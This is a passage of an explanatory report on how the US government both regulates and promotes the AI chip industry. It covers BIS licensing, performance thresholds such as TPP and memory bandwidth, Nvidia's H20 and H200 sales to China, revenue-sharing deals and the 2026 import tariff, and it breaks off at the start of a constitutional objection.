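# Governments as regulators and promoters of AI: export controls, safety rules and economic competition

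## What it means for a government to regulate and promote AI at once

Several governments regulate the companies that make artificial intelligence (AI), or the chips it runs on, while also trying to help those companies grow. The United States is the most prominent case, because many of the leading AI developers and chip designers are based there. At the start of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, applied a presumption of denial to sales of advanced AI chips to China, meaning that it refused applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. On January 13, BIS announced that it would instead review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, for the H200, an older but still powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, and for similar products.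 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended easing its own restriction in the announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

A government or government agency that both promotes and regulates an industry has a *dual role*. This is common and not necessarily improper, but it becomes difficult when the two tasks call for different decisions, for instance when a promising export market is also a military rival.

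### The dual role in law

Congress wrote the dual role of BIS into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US chip controls. Its statement of policy (United States Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019) commits the country to restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. Under the same policy, national security requires leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, which in turn requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Officials may use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and must keep evaluating the controls' effect on competitiveness. The Act contains no rule for ranking these objectives when they conflict.

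BIS partly ranks these goals in its undated *BIS guiding principles*. The bureau calls the security of the United States its "paramount concern", but it counts the health of the economy and the competitiveness of industry as parts of security. It also commits to avoiding actions that hurt competitiveness without an appreciable security benefit. Under this broad definition, an official can defend either refusing or approving a sale as a security measure, so appeals to "national security" do little to settle disputes over chips. The problem is older than AI. Congress and successive administrations have struggled for decades to balance security against export competitiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

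### Capture, lobbying, industrial policy and disagreement

Critics of an agency in this position often accuse it of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public purpose lawmakers gave it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for the charge. It defines capture as regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests because of the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs to describe the public interest specifically enough that the description could be refuted, and show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry. They also need to show that the industry pursued the shift deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Profit alone is weak evidence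 of capture, because a company can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

The H200 decision meets some of this test. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, an Axios report by Caputo and Curi (2026), says Nvidia lobbied hard for looser controls, and the government then loosened them. It also says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely persuaded President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. If that argument is right, the change in policy did not depart from the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the intent of statutes. The statute here names competitiveness as a goal, so an easing that helps Nvidia does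 not, on its face, depart from what Congress asked for. Outsiders also lack much of the evidence that could settle the question, because the Act keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, although the responsible committees of Congress can demand them.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and agency altogether. Evidence of weak capture at BIS would be a reason to reform chip controls rather than abolish them.

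Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, and most of it is lawful and ordinary. It can lead to capture, but the two are distinct because lobbying can fail. *Industrial policy* is a government's deliberate support for chosen industries through subsidies, tariffs or purchases. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, the Commerce Department pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. Industrial policy is the promoting half of a dual role, but a government can also use it to support an industry that it barely regulates. Such support may also create a *national champion*, a company whose success a government treats as a national interest.

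Officials can also disagree about where the national interest lies. Caputo and Curi report that in November 2026 Lutnick told colleagues that restricting companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China would start a trade war, and that the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Someone with no tie to Nvidia could hold either view.

### Three aims that can agree or clash

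In these disputes, governments want to deny AI capability to rivals, prevent harm from AI itself (accidents, criminal misuse, systems that escape their developers' control), and increase economic growth. Any two of these aims can favor the same policy in one case and opposing policies in another.

When chips are scarce, denying them to China can also support growth at home, because a chip that China does not get can go to an American data centre. The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them. When supply is ample, a refused sale costs the seller revenue without helping any American buyer. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sees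 the two aims as compatible over the longer term. In a letter to Lutnick, which appears in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she argued that the country cannot keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency does not enforce its own controls. Kessler also appeals to American leadership, but he does so to justify sales rather than stricter enforcement.

The same January rule also requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, which serves both denial and the prevention of harm. The two aims would conflict, however, if an American laboratory found a way to make models more reliable. Sharing the method with Chinese developers could prevent accidents but could also make Chinese military systems work better.

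A safety testing rule can enlarge the market for AI, because a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic model that has passed a credible test. But it can also delay a product by months while a competitor abroad takes the customers.

### Export controls and safety rules

An *export control* is a legal requirement to obtain government permission before supplying a listed item, or access to it, to certain places or people or for certain uses. A safety rule governs how a company builds, tests or releases an AI system, and it usually protects people at home as well as abroad. The two can be confused because both may require "testing". Before an H200 chip leaves for China, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from the shipment. The laboratory checks the chip's processing speed and memory against the licence application, but does not assess how safely a model trained on the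 chip will behave.

A government can therefore loosen safety rules while tightening export controls, so calling it "stricter on AI" is unclear without specifying which rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

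Different offices also do the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, an index from the Biden years, lists BIS and the US AI Safety Institute as separate bodies within the Commerce Department. The institute, which the department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests models and has no part in deciding who may buy chips.

### The supply chain in outline

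The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the chips used to train and run AI models. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells equipment for printing the finest circuit patterns. The chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out *compute*, the processing capacity for training and running models. The largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, and Alibaba is a leading Chinese provider. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France use this compute, though some also own data centres.

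Each of these states has companies it wants to see grow, and a decision in Washington can cause a Dutch or Korean supplier to lose sales. US law covers *reexports*, which are shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, but the United States cannot control the whole supply chain alone. The 2018 Act states that controls shared by several countries are the most effective, and that controls imposed by one country are less effective at keeping buyers from goods that are widely available elsewhere.

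### How a US export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defence bill. According to the legal briefing *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018), it gave permanent statutory authority to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. For years, presidents had used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. The Act gives the President authority to control exports and assigns most of the daily work to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Department also seeks trade and investment. Its web page *Bureau of Industry and Security* shows the bureau's mission near a claim that Secretary Lutnick's first year brought 20 trade deals and more than $9.94 trillion in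 investment commitments.

BIS sets out the path of an application in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of its regulations on licensing:

1. The company applies. The Act forbids BIS to charge a fee. Within nine days of registering a complete application, BIS approves it, gives notice that it intends to refuse, returns it, or refers it to other departments.
2. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. A department has 30 days from referral to recommend approval or denial, and has to give a legal basis for recommending denial. BIS treats silence as no objection.
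3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency body, the *Operating Committee (OC)*, whose chair weighs the recommendations and decides.
4. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs and which also votes.
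5. The head of a department that loses there can appeal to the President.

Officials have 90 days in total to resolve the application or refer it to the President. Some steps do not count toward the 90 days, including checks on the buyer and delays the applicant agrees to.

These appeals check Commerce's promotional side, because a determined Defense Department can take its objection to a particular sale as far as the White House. They do less to influence whether Commerce writes a new rule or adds a company to the *Entity List*, the US list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence that officials usually refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of this in November 2026, in a clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026). Four departments and agencies had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, a company suspected of *diversion* (moving controlled goods to a buyer, place or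 use that the law does not allow), but "Commerce has the pen", Bessent said. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, report that Trump approved action on suspected diversion three times in 2026 while Commerce held back. A department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

Once Commerce decides to act, it can move very fast. Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from that procedure and from the usual provisions for challenging an agency's decision in court, although the President has to notify two congressional committees of changes in advance. The Act also lets BIS tell a single company by individual notice that it needs a licence. Speed is useful when officials tighten a control, because a long comment period would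 give foreign buyers time to stockpile. That reason does not apply when officials loosen one, yet the January 2026 rule took effect on January 15, two days after its announcement and without public comment.

Ten months later BIS instead tightened its controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *Remote access* is the use of chips in a distant data centre over a network, without owning or importing them. The new rule requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. BIS filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies could send comments for 60 days after publication, but they already had to comply by then. Commerce did not write this rule. The bureau's press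 release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff.

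## How performance limits decide which chips need a licence

Whether an exporter needs one of these licences depends mainly on the chip's specifications. BIS first set performance limits for AI chips in October 2022, and has since changed both the limits and what they measure. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them.

### From a security aim to a number

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the security case in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China's armed forces were using advanced computers to speed up decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that advanced AI tools helped to track Chinese citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, also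 makes it hard for a seller to tell who will end up using a product. BIS therefore required a licence for any sufficiently fast chip going to China, whoever the buyer, and applied a presumption of denial to most applications.

The method was an old one. In the 1980s export officials already took account of a computer's "processing data rate", which NIST, the US government's standards institute, described as essentially a bit-processing rate. The modern counterpart is *total processing performance* (TPP), which officials defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

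TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI models repeat an enormous number of times. The formula doubles the count because manufacturers' data sheets conventionally treat the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score whichever format the manufacturer advertises.

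A chip's total processing performance (TPP) score covers all its processing units and uses the highest theoretical rate the manufacturer claims, even if customers get less in practice. If different number formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The score excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, which can double the advertised rate. Without that gain, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

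### The 2022 limits and the chips designed to fit them

A chip crossed the 2022 limits only if it met two conditions. It had to have what BIS would later call a TPP of at least 4,800, equivalent to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, met both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s.

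Nvidia could keep selling to China without a licence if its chips got under just one of the two limits. It did this with the A800 and the H800, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. These were essentially the A100 and the H100 with slower links to other chips. The H800 also had weaker high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. The slower links delayed the training of large models, because developers train them on many chips that have to keep exchanging intermediate results. But the processors kept their speed for AI work, and engineers could find ways to reduce the delay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised its calculations to make up for the slow links.

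Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips. BIS had meant to allow some trade, and later described the 2022 limits as a "calibrated approach" that also sought to avoid undercutting American technology leadership. Under such a limit, a seller's best permitted product will usually be as close to the limit as possible.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

Within a year the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips that didn't need a licence could train AI models nearly as well as those that did. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on link speed, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their processing power alone. It also added a measure called *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits that are made with modern "non-planar" transistors. Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced each restricted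 chip with several smaller ones that together were just as powerful.

The revised limits had two tiers:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sending an upper-tier data-centre chip to China required a licence. For a lower-tier one, the exporter could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. BIS exempted chips designed for other purposes, such as gaming, if their TPP was under 4,800.

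Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both tiers. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. The H20 is an H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity removed, and if its circuits cover the same 814 square millimetres, its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 line. BIS had aimed the density measure at small, efficient chips, but Nvidia met it with a large chip of reduced capacity.

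### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very high *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data moves between a chip's processor and its memory. The 2022 and 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and the 2022 condition on link speed expressly excluded traffic to and from the kind of memory the H20 used.

Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering questions. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 moves 4,000 GB/s, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second, which caps its output for a single user at about 57 tokens a second. The H100 moves 3,350 GB/s and reaches about 48. Each token takes only about 140 billion operations, which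 even the H20 could do some 2,000 times a second, so bandwidth sets the limit. The permitted H20 could therefore outperform the forbidden H100 at this task. The H100 is far better at training models and at serving many users at once, because these tasks involve much more arithmetic each time the parameters are read.

The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory has also been widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A limit on arithmetic speed alone is therefore less and less useful for judging how well a chip runs models.

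Officials corrected this in steps. In 2024 BIS restricted the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers package with AI chips, but, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies could therefore still buy the memory as part of an H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

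### The January 2026 ceiling

The January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the published limits. The measure is *total DRAM bandwidth*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the combined rate, in GB/s, at which data moves between the chip and its main memory, whether or not the two share a package. It excludes bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices if the link speed already includes that bandwidth. A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It still needs a licence, and the exporter must meet further conditions on supply, security and testing.

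The table shows the formula's results for five chips, based on the manufacturers' specifications. The H100 figures are for the version used in large servers. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips after the H100 and H200.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Against the 2023 limits | Against the 2026 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
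| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both tiers | Below |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Upper tier | Below |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Upper tier | Below |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Upper tier | Below |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Upper tier | Above on both measures |

The MI325X, already on sale, is 81 points (0.4 percent) below the TPP limit and about 8 percent below the bandwidth limit. The H200 is about 25 percent below each limit. BIS named both chips in the rule as examples of what would qualify, and limited the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia designed new chips to fit under earlier limits, but manufacturers cannot do that under this policy.

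Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how such changes affect the gap between the chips that American and Chinese buyers can get. They compared the B300, a faster Blackwell chip, with the best chip Nvidia could export under each set of limits. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best under the later limits. Allowing the H200 brought the ratio back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which Nvidia designed for the 2022 limits. The new policy is looser than the 2022 limits in that it does not cap how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The January rule only requires exporters to report this speed, which is 900 GB/s for the H200, well over the 2022 limit.

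The larger ratio also overstates China's disadvantage in running models, because the B300 has only about twice the H20's memory bandwidth. All these ratios apply only if the controls work and no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

### Chips made outside the United States

Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS has used versions of it for years, and in October 2022 created one for advanced computing. A foreign-made chip comes under US law if three things are true:

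1. It exceeds the performance limits.
2. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a factory that is itself such a product, wholly or in a major component.
3. The company supplying it knows that it is going to China, or into equipment going there. In 2023 BIS extended this to a wider group of countries, partly to block resale through them.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 5,000 and orders it from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that relies on American chipmaking tools. TSMC would need a US licence to deliver the chip, even though the chip would never pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote two related rules in 2022, one for parts going into Chinese supercomputers and one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The bureau explained that many supercomputer parts based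 on American technology come from other countries, where conventional controls would not stop them.

The January 2026 easing applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

The rule's reach depends on foreign factories continuing to need American tools. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that foreign manufacturers would remove American technology from their products in response. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to narrow the rule but said it would watch for this. Here the government's roles as regulator and promoter support each other, because American toolmakers that keep their customers also preserve the government's power over what those customers sell.

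### Objective drift

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US controls on AI use precise thresholds that no one has shown to serve their purpose. Officials justify the controls by the danger that others will turn AI into a weapon, but have never settled on a working definition of that danger. They regulate compute instead, because they can count and inspect it. Without an agreed harm to test a limit against, anyone who wants to change the limit faces no fixed burden of proof. Security then becomes "a label attached to whatever threshold was convenient", and the debate shifts from preventing threats to bargaining over industrial advantage.

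Gupta and Reddie offer two main examples of this drift. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that rationed advanced chips among groups of countries, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. They argue that officials did not test either change against credible scenarios of misuse.

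Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute is a poor guide to military danger. Ukraine's army uses small AI models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. There is a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that does not require the fastest chips. Gupta and Reddie would define the weaponisation of AI by what people intend to do with a system and what it can demonstrably do, and measure that with regularly updated tests.

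The argument for numerical limits is that they are practical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises it by saying that regulators can detect compute, because training a large model takes conspicuous facilities and a great deal of power, can withhold it by controlling chip sales, and can measure it. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet, and a laboratory can check the result, but no laboratory can determine from an H200 whether its owner will model proteins or warheads. The tests that Gupta and Reddie propose would help officials judge a finished AI system or justify a particular threshold, but could not settle whether a given shipment of chips may leave the country.

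The claim that numerical limits are also hard to evade is weaker. It is difficult to lie about a chip's TPP, but Nvidia twice legally designed its way around the limits. Ansari adds that chip controls depend on other abilities, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through other countries, and stopping buyers from renting equivalent power or combining weaker chips. Limits can still have an effect when companies design around them. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, which is a serious handicap for training a large model.

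The charge of drift fits the decisions of 2022 and 2023 less well than some of the others. In 2022 BIS named in some detail the military uses that worried it, and in 2023 it tightened the limits, at a cost to Nvidia, when it found that permitted chips could do nearly the same work as restricted ones. Neither decision looks like a concession to industry. Officials who weigh competitiveness are also following the 2018 Act. A clear definition of weaponisation might not have prevented the reversals of 2025, since a new administration could have revised the definition too.

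The January 2026 ceiling is much better evidence for Gupta and Reddie's argument. In 2022 the stated aim was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation and surveillance. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Exporting a chip can be consistent with the 2026 aim but still undermine the 2022 one, because a military program needs only enough computing for its task, regardless of how much the United States has. The rule also does not link a TPP of 21,000 to anything that a Chinese laboratory could do above that level but not below it, so the figure makes sense mainly as a limit set just above the MI325X.

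Officials have explained such choices better in the past. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, cited technological change when it eased a control on microprocessors. Four years later, the government replaced its main measure of computer performance. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register, explains that the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce had found that the old formula no longer met national security objectives, because it rated cheap, widely available machines the same as specialised ones with greater military value.

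## What the United States has let Nvidia sell to China, and at what price

US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China changed repeatedly between 2025 and 2026. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, agreed in July to let them resume, and in August asked for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. All of these sales needed a licence, a requirement the government used first to stop sales and later to seek a share of the revenue.

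### Security, revenue and bargaining

A government can use export licences to protect security, by granting or refusing them according to the harm the goods could do and setting conditions that reduce that harm. It can also use them to raise revenue, by requiring a payment in return for permission. Or it can restrict a sale as a way to bargain, so that another government will make concessions to have the restriction lifted.

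One can judge the purpose of an export licence by what would turn a refusal into an approval. If officials would change their decision on evidence that the buyer has no military customers, they are using the licence to protect security. If they would change it for a payment, they are using the licence to raise revenue, because a payment does not make the buyer any less dangerous. If they would change it because the buyer's government has made a concession on some other product, they are using the licence to bargain.

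One decision can serve several of these purposes. A charge on each chip may discourage some purchases, and a bargain may improve security overall if the United States gets something its armed forces need in return. Officials who defend a decision this way still have to show that the gain outweighs the danger that led them to restrict the chip.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the security risk of Chinese buyers using the chips in a supercomputer or diverting them to one. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

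Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, which Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as a quiet reversal. The chip was the same, and officials announced no new safeguard against its use in supercomputers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made the resumption part of a trade deal with China over magnets. By the test above, the restriction had changed from a security measure to a bargaining tool.

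In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for permission to make them, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip, the MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down. This bargaining makes it hard to see the payment as a security measure, since nobody linked either percentage to a level of risk. A White House spokeswoman said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

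Very little money was at stake in the end. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company. The summary attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Nvidia reported total revenue of $57 billion that quarter (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Even if the arrangement covered every H20 sold, the government's 15 percent would have been about $7.5 million.

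### The H200 and the January 2026 conditions

Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on December 8, 2025, saying he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese customers. Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule that put the decision into effect. The rule does not mention the 25 percent. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must provide nine certifications on matters such as American supply, the buyer's customers and the chips themselves. BIS committed to checking the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

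The condition against delaying American orders beyond normal lead times protects American cloud companies and AI developers. It covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the H200. BIS could check the exporter's certification against the company's order book and ask American customers whether their deliveries are late. Nvidia would have found it hard to certify compliance in November 2025, when it was citing shortages of memory and factory capacity, according to VectorShift.

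The condition on *foundry capacity*, meaning production at factories such as TSMC's that make chips designed by other companies, protects the output of chips for US use that are at least as advanced as those exported. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the two could compete for the same production lines. BIS would have to rely partly on judgement, because TSMC's records would not show what it would have made without the Chinese orders. The problem would not arise for chips already in stock.

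Several conditions concern the buyer and are meant to prevent diversion of the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It also has to describe the site's physical security and obtain the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which are the checks a data centre makes before letting someone use its computers. BIS can easily read the procedures, but it is much harder to check whether the buyer follows them, because American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

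The exporter also has to list the chips' intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have parent companies there. The list would help officials notice a military customer that rents an H200 instead of buying one. To verify the list, officials would have to compare it with the data centre's usage records, which the Chinese operator holds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also bars buyers that rent out computing from transferring the *weights* of the resulting AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, rents out computing and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model that it had trained on licensed H200s. Officials could see that a company had released a model,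 but might struggle to prove which chips it was trained on.

The testing condition is the easiest to enforce. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each shipment and checks the chips' processing, their memory and the speed of their links to other chips. It must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and it may earn nothing from the sale except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. Testing protects the performance limits because it would reveal a faster chip mislabelled as an H200.

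### How the 50 percent cap works

The rule also limits how many chips can go to China. The combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product that the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Those American shipments are counted from the date the product first went on sale in the United States to the date of the application.

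If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American users, each with a TPP of 15,832, their total is 15.832 billion. Half of that, 7.916 billion, allows 500,000 H200s for China. If Nvidia then ships another 200,000 in the United States, a later application could bring the Chinese total to 600,000. The calculation leaves out the faster chips that American buyers also have, so the cap is not half of America's total computing power.

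The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule expresses the cap in units shipped, while the legal text uses TPP. The two methods give the same answer for a single product, but they could differ if an application covered several products and officials added them together. Suppose Nvidia had shipped American users 1 million H200s and 1 million of the older A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992 each. It could send China 500,000 of each under a cap on units, or about 658,000 H200s and no A100s under a combined TPP cap, which a Chinese developer would probably prefer.

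BIS could check the cap by comparing Nvidia's sales records with customs data. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 H200s and AMD MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. For all of those chips to go to China within the cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million of the same models to American users. The two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, which would require American shipments of at least 6.8 million.

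### Why the chips pass through the United States

The January easing covers only chips exported from the United States, so a licensed H200 has to pass through the country instead of going directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a Chinese buyer. This makes it an import, which the President can tax.

Trump imposed that tax on January 14, 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect. His proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty covers chips including the H200 and MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. The duty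 on an H200 with a customs value of $30,000 would be $7,500.

The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry or public bodies. Chips bound for China fit none of these exemptions. The law firm White & Case therefore describes the tariff as covering chips "not intended for use in the United States" in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

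Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty through a refund called *drawback*. The proclamation allows no drawback, so the government keeps the duty when an H200 leaves for China. Importers can also often avoid duty by keeping goods in a *foreign trade zone*, a site inside the country that customs law treats as outside US customs territory, and exporting them from there. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that chips covered by the tariff must enter such a zone in "privileged foreign status". This status fixes the tariff rate that applies if the chips later enter the American market, but would not by itself tax a chip that went straight from the zone to China. The BIS rule makes that route harder because the laboratory must do its testing in US customs territory, so at least the tested sample has to leave the zone.

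The national security reasons in the proclamation do not fit this tax well. They concern American dependence on foreign factories, since the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. An H200 that briefly passes through an American laboratory on its way to China does not add to that dependence. The government's best answer is that the tariff encourages domestic manufacturing, because an H200 made in the United States would owe no import duty. But then the government would receive nothing when that chip was sold to China, and the 25 percent that Trump announced would need another legal basis.

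### The legal objections

Critics of the H20 deal pointed to the US Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Their argument runs as follows:

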